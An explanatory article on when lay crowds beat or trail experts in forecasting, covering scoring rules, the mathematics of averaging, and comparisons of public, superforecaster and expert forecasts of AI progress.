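# When lay crowds beat or trail experts on emerging technology

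## What does it mean for a lay crowd to beat experts?

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that the average of many people's answers can be closer to the truth than most of the individual answers, and can sometimes match a specialist's. Researchers have looked for the effect in guesses about weights, elections, sports results and wars. New technologies are a harder case. Specialists in artificial intelligence disagree widely about where it is going, and pollsters also ask the public about it. Studies that compare the two groups reach different results, partly because they define "crowd", "expert" and "beat" differently.

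The first well-known measurement of a crowd's accuracy comes from a cattle show. The English statistician Francis Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, described a competition at Plymouth in which visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. He borrowed the cards, threw out 13 defective or illegible ones and ranked the other 787. The middle guess, or median, was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, which Galton thought "creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment". Kenneth Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found copying errors. The corrected median was 1,208 pounds, and the mean guess matched the ox's actual weight of 1,197 pounds.

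It is less clear that the crowd was a lay one. F. H. Perry-Coste, writing to the journal *Nature* from Cornwall, where such contests were popular, argued that most entrants were probably butchers, farmers or other cattle men, and that Galton had measured a "vox expertorum", a voice of experts. In *Ballot Box*, Galton (1907) replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, that the worst guesses were very far off, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. He admitted that he had no facts to test any of this, and suggested adding a line for "Occupation" to future cards.

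### Who is in the crowd

A lay crowd is a group of people without specialist training in the question, whose answers are combined. An expert is a person with recognised professional or academic knowledge of the subject asked about, so a heart surgeon is a layperson on computer chips. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully chosen panel, LEAP, of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

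Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, whether or not they know the subject. Murphy and colleagues use the term for people who finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for forecasts about world affairs.

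Studies most often misclassify the fourth group, self-selected enthusiasts, who have no credentials in the subject but follow it closely and volunteer to forecast it. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 volunteers from the IARPA tournament, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. Entry required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83 per cent were men. They scored above the general population on intelligence and political knowledge. Few people would call that group "the public", yet arguments about crowds and experts often use its forecasts to represent the crowd. The same is true of Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) classifies both as "crowd forecasting",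 which is accurate but doesn't show that their users are self-selected.

The meaning of "expert" varies just as much. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) uses "expert forecasters" for ten people whom Metaculus hired because they had forecast well before. They resemble superforecasters far more than they resemble LEAP's professors. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that when AI researchers write that a system has reached "superforecaster level", they usually mean the level of a group's combined forecast rather than one person's score.

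### Four comparisons

Even once the groups are settled, they can be compared in several ways. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of households in some country will own a home robot in ten years, and the answer turns out to be 40. Five laypeople guessed 10, 20, 35, 60 and 90, and four robotics experts guessed 28, 34, 46 and 48. A simple rule that extends the sales trend of the past few years in a straight line gave 42.

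The laypeople missed by 25 points on average and the experts by 8. But the lay guesses fell on both sides of the truth, so their errors mostly cancel in the mean. The lay mean is 43, and the experts' mean is 39.

| Comparison | Errors, in points | Closer |
|---|---|---|
| Average layperson against average expert | 25 against 8 | Expert |
| Lay crowd's mean against a single typical expert | 3 against 8 | Lay crowd |
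| Lay crowd's mean against the experts' mean | 3 against 1 | Experts |
| Either group's mean against the trend rule | Lay crowd 3, experts 1, trend rule 2 | Experts, then the trend rule, then the lay crowd |

A newspaper could truthfully report from these numbers that the public beat the experts, because 43 is closer than any of the four experts came. It could just as truthfully report that the experts won. Now suppose the experts had all leaned the same way and guessed 48, 50, 54 and 56. Their mean of 52 is 12 points out, so the lay crowd easily beats them, even though the typical layperson is still about twice as far off as the typical expert. So a finding that individual experts know more than individual laypeople is not enough to decide which group's average to trust.

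Which comparison matters depends on the choice at hand. A minister who can consult only one adviser needs to know whether a poll would do better than that adviser. A ministry that could as easily survey forty specialists as a thousand citizens needs to compare the two groups' averages. A study that pits hundreds of laypeople against one expert mostly tests the effect of averaging. Galton's ox-weighing contest compared a crowd with individuals. A quarter of the guesses were below 1,162 pounds and another quarter were above 1,236, so the mean did far better than most competitors. One competitor guessed the correct weight, 1,197 pounds, but nobody could have picked out that card beforehand. The cards didn't list occupations, so Galton could not compare the butchers' average with everyone else's.

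People most often leave out the comparison with a simple rule. Mellers and colleagues recall the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that professionals, asked for the chances of political events up to five years ahead, often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. A lay crowd can beat experts who forecast that poorly and still make forecasts that are no use.

### How to score a probability

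When people estimate a quantity, such as a weight or a percentage of households, the error is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Many forecasts about technology are probabilities instead, and a forecast of 40 per cent is never simply right or wrong. These forecasts are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better.

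Suppose one person gives an event a 10 per cent chance, another gives it 40 per cent, and it happens. Their scores are (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Both thought the event unlikely, but the more confident person gets more than twice the penalty. If the event had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters could play the older systems by announcing something other than what they believed. His score gives them no reason to. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the score to expect is

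*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

Under this formula, a single event is weak evidence of skill. If the true chance of an event is 10 per cent, a forecaster who says 10 per cent has an expected score of 0.09, and one who says 40 per cent has an expected score of 0.18. But one time in ten the event will happen, and the worse forecaster will get the better score. Separating skill from luck requires a series of resolved questions, ones whose outcomes are known.

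Studies use different scoring scales, so their scores can't always be compared directly. Brier added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, and Mellers and colleagues use the same one. A 75 per cent forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 on that scale, but 0.0625 on the scale above, which runs from 0 to 1.

In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who followed the simple rule of saying "30 per cent" every time would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, so whoever made them could tell wet periods from dry ones.

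*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives scores for human groups on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test (lower scores are better). The median answer of about eight superforecasters per question scored 0.111. The median answer of about 49 members of the public scored 0.145, and the mean of the same public answers scored 0.159. These scores compare the combined forecasts of two groups, and the lay crowd did worse despite having about six times as many people.

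How researchers summarise the scores can matter more than who made the forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* gives the ten forecasters hired by Metaculus a Brier score of 0.0225, against 0.1352 for OpenAI's model o3. But 0.0225 is their median score over 157 questions. A Brier score is ordinarily a mean, and theirs was 0.1573. If the figure for o3 is a mean, the hired forecasters did worse than the model. A median ignores how bad the worst misses were, while a Brier score squares the errors so that large misses count more.

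### The claim about intelligence analysts

One much-repeated claim has nearly all of these problems. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters in the IARPA tournament had done about 30 per cent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team, have since made clear that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst, although the claim sounds like a person-for-person comparison. The result that does exist is that, on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the team's best method was 34.7 per cent more accurate than the analysts' internal prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the group's probability.

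That method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy whose members posted under their forum names, re-examined the same study. The volunteers' simple average did notably worse than the analysts, while a prediction market among the volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market. So the volunteers lost, tied or clearly won in the same tournament, depending on how their answers were combined. The study's researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, although they reported that several others came within 2 per cent of it.

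It is also uncertain whether the analysts were answering as experts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, notes that they were a small, self-selected group within the intelligence workforce, and may be better at forecasting than their colleagues. A commenter on the Arb review raised the opposite worry, that analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialties. For example, someone who studies the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

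### Questions with no outcome to score

Everything so far assumes that the correct answer eventually becomes known, but for many questions about a new technology it never will. LEAP asks its panel what share of ride-hailing trips in the United States driverless taxis will provide in 2030, and in 2030 somebody can count the trips. No count can settle how many deaths a year from driverless cars would be acceptable if human drivers kill more, or whether a city should license the cars next year. A poll may well find that engineers and the public differ over acceptable deaths, but neither side would have made a forecasting error. A crowd can beat experts only on the first of these three questions.

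Questions about what to do are hard to score because they mix a forecast with a value judgement. Suppose two residents vote on a ban. One puts the chance of a serious accident in the first year at 2 per cent and would tolerate 1 per cent. The other puts it at 10 per cent and would tolerate 20. The first votes for the ban and the second votes against it, although the second expects far more danger. Someone who sees only the vote count can't tell this. If the pollster asks for the chance and the tolerance separately, they can check the chances against what happens a year later and treat the tolerances as value judgements.

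The question "Will AI progress be rapid?" has no agreed measure, so Murphy and colleagues asked people to forecast whether the average LEAP panellist in 2030 will describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. These forecasts can be scored, but only against a later opinion.

Galton applied the median both to estimates that can be checked and to decisions that can't, without noting the difference. He compared the average competitor's fitness to judge an ox with the average voter's fitness to judge political issues, and he proposed that juries set damages, and councils set grants, by taking the median of their members' figures. But a grant has no true size to check the median against. He argued for the median on the grounds that a majority would vote down any other figure as too high or too low. That is a good reason to think a grant is fair, but it gives no reason to think an estimate is accurate.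 At Plymouth, 434 of the 787 competitors guessed more than the correct weight of 1,197 pounds, so a majority would have voted it down as too low.

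## Why can an average of poor guesses be accurate, and when does averaging fail?

Half of the competitors at Plymouth missed the ox's weight by more than 35 pounds, yet their mean was exact, because the high and low guesses cancelled. A short piece of algebra gives the amount that cancels. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses

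The variance is the average squared distance between the guesses and their own mean, so it measures how widely people disagree.

To prove the theorem, call one person's guess *x*, the mean of all the guesses *c* and the true value *t*. The person's error, *x* − *t*, is the sum of *x* − *c* and *c* − *t*. Squaring it gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *c*)² + 2(*x* − *c*)(*c* − *t*) + (*c* − *t*)².

Averaging every term over the whole group removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The left side is then the average squared individual error, and the right side is the variance plus the squared error of the average. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

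The theorem holds for any list of numbers, no matter who is guessing or what they know. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) points out that it is equivalent to the definition of the variance.

Suppose three people guess 40, 60 and 80. Their mean is 60 and their variance is (400 + 0 + 400)/3, or about 267. The table gives the result for two possible true values.

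| | Truth is 60 | Truth is 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual errors | 20, 0, 20 | 54, 34, 14 |
| Average squared individual error | 267 | 1,423 |
| Variance of the guesses | 267 | 267 |
| Squared error of the average | 0 | 1,156 |
| Error of the average | 0 | 34 |

If the truth is 94, all three people guessed too low. An error in the same direction across a group is called shared bias. Averaging still helps a little, since the typical individual error (the square root of 1,423) is about 38 and the average misses by 34. But adding a thousand people with the same spread of guesses wouldn't help, because the average would still be 60. Jack Soll, a decision researcher quoted in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, says that a crowd does well when its opinions "bracket" the truth, with some too high and some too low.

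The theorem guarantees less than people often take from it. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that it puts the crowd's squared error no higher than the average individual's, which doesn't mean that the crowd beats most of its members. If four people guess 60, a fifth guesses 100 and the truth is 60, the mean is 68 and four of the five did better. (The median would have been exact. The choice between means, medians and weights comes later.)

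The theorem also doesn't imply that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate. A change in the guesses usually changes the average individual error as well as the variance, so more variety doesn't help if it comes from people being further off. For example, if the true value is 60 and the 80 in the three guesses above is replaced with 140, the variance rises from 267 to 1,867, but the average goes from exact to 20 too high. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a similar case in which the variance more than triples and the squared error of the average grows more than fortyfold.

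### Errors that go together

Few crowds are perfectly independent. Two people who read the same story about robots will probably be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if their errors always match. Suppose that each person's errors average out to zero over many questions and have a typical size *s*, and that any two people's errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the error in an average of *n* people is then

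*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

The variance of the summed errors contains *s*² for each of the *n* people, plus *rs*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people. Averaging divides the sum by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*² and gives the expression above.

Only the term containing *n* shrinks as the crowd grows. With *s* = 20, the typical error of the average (the square root of its variance) is as follows.

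| Number of people | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 11.0 |

When the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, going from 10 people to 1,000 improves the answer by 1.2 points. Even an unlimited number of such people would do no better than three or four independent ones. According to Soll, adding a second person helps as much as going from 10 people to 50. In this example, adding a second person helps about four times as much, improving the answer by 3.9 points compared with 1.0.

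The formula also shows how laypeople who know less can beat experts. Suppose ten experts have a typical error of 15 but a correlation of 0.6, because they trained in the same departments and use the same data. Their average has a typical error of 12. If a thousand laypeople have a typical error of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, their average has a typical error of 9.5, which beats the experts' even though a typical layperson's error is twice an expert's. If the laypeople's correlation is 0.3, their average has a typical error of about 16, and the experts do better. So the result can depend on how similar the mistakes are within each group, which most polls don't measure.

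One question isn't enough to distinguish correlated errors from a lasting bias, because an error that everyone happens to share on that question looks the same as a bias. An analyst can distinguish them by checking many resolved questions. If a crowd always predicts that new technology will arrive five years earlier than it does, the analyst can add five years to its forecasts. If the crowd is five years early on some technologies and five years late on others, with no pattern, its members' errors are still correlated, but nobody can correct them in advance.

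People can lower the correlation between their errors by using different sources. In two experiments, *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) compared crowds whose members chose a decision aid with crowds whose members got the same aids at random. The 947 people in one experiment predicted inflation, and the 1,198 in the other played an estimation game. The crowds whose members chose were more accurate because they used a variety of aids and so made a variety of errors, not because they converged on the best aid.

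Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When is a crowd wise?*, worked out when a crowd's average should beat a member picked at random, allowing for biased and correlated judges. The crowd gained most when its members' errors were negatively correlated rather than independent, so that one person tended to be high when another was low. Seeing other people's answers usually makes errors more positively correlated, and later sections cover the experiments on this.

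### Counting votes

Many polls ask a yes-or-no question, so they produce votes to count rather than guesses to average. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet analysed this case in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same chance of choosing it, and that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others. If that chance is above a half, the majority of a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

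If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. On average about 61 of them vote correctly, give or take 5, so the correct side seldom falls below the 51 votes it needs.

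If each of the 101 voters is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives the majority about a 2 per cent chance of being right. When people are slightly misinformed, a large vote is therefore much less accurate than asking one of them.

Secret ballots don't make voters independent in the sense the theorem requires. People who never speak to each other still share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so if misleading evidence fools one of them, it will probably fool others (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

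Suppose that news coverage is sound on three quarters of questions and misleading on the rest. Each voter is right 70 per cent of the time when the coverage is sound and 30 per cent when it misleads, which is 60 per cent overall. A majority of 101 voters is nearly always right when the coverage is sound and nearly always wrong when it misleads, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the voters' errors were independent. Even a majority of a million voters would be right only about 75 per cent of the time. For this reason, Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the idea that huge crowds become infallible, while defending the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

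### Football bettors who shared an intuition

In a betting experiment, a real crowd with money at stake shared a bias. In American football, bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which the stronger team (the favourite) must win for a bet on it to pay. If the New England Patriots are favoured by 6.5 points over the Pittsburgh Steelers, a bet on the Patriots pays only if they win by 7 or more. A good spread makes a bet on either team equally likely to pay.

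In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011), fans wagered more than $20,000 on professional games over a season. The researchers set the spreads against the favourites, so a crowd using its knowledge well should have bet more often on the underdogs. The fans bet more often on the favourites, even when they knew the spreads were unfair to those teams. Their bias towards favourites grew over the season, which Simmons and colleagues relate to fans explaining their results to themselves in ways that rewarded intuitive choices.

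*How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a Data Colada blog post by Simmons, explains why people tend to bet on favourites. When asked which side to bet on, people first think about the easier question of who will win, and the answer is usually the favourite. They rarely talk themselves out of that first impression. In a contest at the Wharton business school, with 239 predictions over 16 weeks, every one of Simmons's colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. Simmons ignored his own impressions, followed a statistical model and won.

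Ordinary betting would largely hide this bias. When spreads are fair, favourites and underdogs beat them about equally often, so habitually backing favourites does little harm. The crowd's error showed only because the spreads were wrong in a known direction. A crowd can have a good record simply because its bias did not affect the results.

The fans did much better when they estimated the point difference instead of choosing a side, and their estimates were unbiased. Someone who expects the Patriots to win by 4 has in effect bet against them at a spread of 6.5, without being distracted by the question of who will win. So the bias came partly from the form of the question.

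Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the betting data and found that the crowd, though inaccurate, did better than its individual members. This is consistent with the diversity prediction theorem, under which a crowd can beat its average member and still be badly wrong.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Page went beyond the theorem about averages in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), arguing that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals. Writers on democracy and hiring have relied heavily on this result. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* makes clear that Hong and Page meant diversity in how people represent and approach a problem, not in race, gender or age.

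Part of their evidence was a simulation in which problem solvers search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a loop. Each problem solver is a rule made up of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, in a set order. The rule 12, 4, 13, for example, checks the position 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the cycle until no step helps. There are 6,840 such rules. Hong and Page compared a group of the ten rules that did best on their own with a group of ten picked at random, and the random group did better. They argued that the best rules resemble each other and get stuck in the same places, while a mixed group usually has some rule that can move on.

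They also offered a mathematical proof, which Page later called as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the proof and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem is false as stated because it allows two positions to have equal value. One rule can then move the group from the first position to the second, and another can move it back, so the group never reaches the best position.

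Adding an assumption that no two positions are equally good repairs this, but Thompson argued that the repaired theorem is nearly trivial. It assumes that each rule working alone sometimes stops short of the best position, and that from every other position some rule can find an improvement. So all the rules together always reach the best position, and no single rule always does. The comparison also depends on having unlimited copies of each rule, whereas an employer can't hire multiple copies of the best applicant. Thompson's illustration has six rules, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group containing all six. Ten thousand throws will produce well over fifty copies of the best rule, so the "best fifty" are all identical and do no better than one, and the group with all six rules wins.

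Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but she disputed its meaning. The theorem doesn't cover the simulation, because in the simulation all the rules can get stuck in the same place. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributed the result to randomness. That test is weaker than it looks because the score compares rules position by position. It counts 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps, so a group can get the maximum score even if its members search in much the same way.

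Her objections to the theorem hold up better. Romaniega gives a shorter proof of the repaired version and shows that small changes can reverse its conclusion. The able group wins if one member of the diverse group makes the answer worse from one starting point and a disagreement ends the search. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, the advantage of random groups depends on a rugged problem, where good answers are scattered with no pattern, and on a large stock of possible methods.

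*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes an experiment in which Krause and colleagues found that diversity beat ability when people guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

Applying Hong and Page's model to forecasts raises a more basic difficulty. In the model, everyone can tell at once whether a new position is better than the old one, so a good suggestion from anybody is never lost. A group forecasting the number of home robots in ten years cannot tell a right number from a wrong one, and can only weigh the answers against each other.

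### What to look for before the answer is known

A reader who has a poll in hand and no outcome yet can look for these signs that the crowd is likely to do well:

- Its members have seen the thing they are estimating, or something close to it, as visitors to a cattle show have seen oxen.
- On similar questions that have since resolved, the group's average was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. For yes-or-no questions, the majority was usually right, including on questions where the obvious answer was wrong.
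- The members learned about the subject from different places. A pollster can ask them where.
- They answered before seeing anyone else's answer.
- The question asks for a number, and an easier question can't quietly take its place.

The number of people matters much less than any of these once it passes a few dozen.

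## Have lay crowds or experts forecast AI progress better?

Experts have forecast AI progress better than lay crowds so far, though neither group has done well. On the questions that have resolved, the public usually expected somewhat slower progress than experts did, and AI advanced faster than either group's median forecast. The evidence comes mainly from a 2022 forecasting tournament, a panel that began in 2025 and a survey of AI enthusiasts.

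### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives for accuracy and for persuading other participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

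Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong?*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread) apart, a gap that could easily be chance. The institute also scored a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom 3 per cent.

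These scores are for individuals, not for each group's median. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. If taking a median had helped the public as much, the public's median would still have been about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant's forecast. To match the participants' median, the public would have needed nearly three times the gain that the participants got.

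The institute also tested two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts beat neither rule. There is weak evidence that their median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This is partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

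Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the result that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
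| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities give average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 per cent. But the four questions aren't independent tests, because language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to be wrong on all four.

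Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. A study of AI alone would have made subject knowledge look much more useful than it was across the whole tournament.

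### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the institute launched LEAP, the panel of 339 experts. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, so researchers can compare lay and expert forecasts on the same questions.

The lay crowd is unusual. Murphy and colleagues explain that the institute first invited about 2,600 people who had been especially engaged in its earlier studies, some of which had lasted weeks. It then recruited more people from two groups that had too few respondents, Republicans over 50 and people whose education stopped at high school. Finally, it weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. Weighting can correct for a shortage of older Republicans, but not for everyone in the sample being willing to spend half an hour on a forecasting survey.

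The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. The institute paid the public $8 a survey and the experts about $167, plus prizes for accurate forecasts. All three groups saw the same background information, including past figures where they existed.

Low effort doesn't seem to explain the public's answers. Murphy and colleagues divided the public sample by accuracy in other studies, and neither the accurate group nor the inaccurate group systematically expected more progress than the other.

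No one seems to have published an overall scoring of LEAP yet, like the one for the tournament, but several of its forecasts are now easy to check. The table gives each group's median.

| Question | Public | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 27% | Close to experts | 31% | 41% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 38% | Close to experts | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
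| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 50% | Close to experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task done with 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | About 10% | About 10% | 10% | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When LEAP asked about it in the summer of 2025, the best score was 19 per cent. The figure of 94 per cent comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist. AI passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

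LEAP also asks forecasters for a range, with what they think is a one-in-four chance that the result will fall below it and a one-in-four chance that it will fall above it. For the end of 2025, the top of the median expert's range was 41.3 per cent, just above the 40.7 per cent that AI reached. The top of the public's range was 35 per cent. For 2030, the experts' range ran from about 52 to 93 per cent and the public's from 36 to 65. The public was further off for 2025 and more confident about 2030, giving a narrower range than the experts did.

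The forecasts about software tasks use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR works out how long each task takes skilled people, then finds the longest tasks that an AI model can do with a given reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the record for 80 per cent reliability was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already higher than the public's forecast for the end of the year, and nearly as high as the other two groups' forecasts.

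The three groups disagreed much more about when a model would manage eight-hour tasks with the same 80 per cent reliability. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In November 2026 METR reported that task lengths at 50 per cent reliability were doubling about every 3.6 months. If task lengths at 80 per cent reliability had grown at that pace since May, they would have passed eight hours in about October 2026.

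Forecasts about coding went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. The improvement was real but smaller than the percentages suggest, so it is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than the FrontierMath scores.

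### A million-dollar mathematics problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). All three groups gave similar forecasts. The median expert put the chance at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

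About a year later, AI appears to have solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Events with a 10 per cent chance do happen, but this one came alongside a run of other results in mathematics that almost nobody had forecast either. Adding a thousand laypeople to the experts would have made little difference, because both groups gave about the same answer.

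Many of the pessimists reasoned from the record of one solution in 25 years, or about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would have been about 9 per cent by the end of 2027 and 19 per cent by the end of 2030. These figures almost exactly match the experts' medians, but I would not read too much into that, since the experts were asked about AI and the record is of solutions by people. The optimists pointed to a remark in January 2025 by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year or a year and a half. The solution came from OpenAI, about 20 months after the remark.

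Other pessimists thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If LEAP scores the question by the prize, these forecasters may do very well for 2027 even if OpenAI's solution, which came 15 months before the deadline, is correct.

AI researchers' forecasts had been even further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, 28 years after OpenAI's result. Eight months later, LEAP's experts answered a differently worded question and thought AI would more likely than not do this by 2040. The conference researchers know as much as anyone about how AI works, so this is a clear case of experts sharing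 a bias about their own subject.

### The AI Digest survey

The people who best forecast AI in 2025 were not laypeople, but most were not established experts either. Around the start of that year, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses.

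| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
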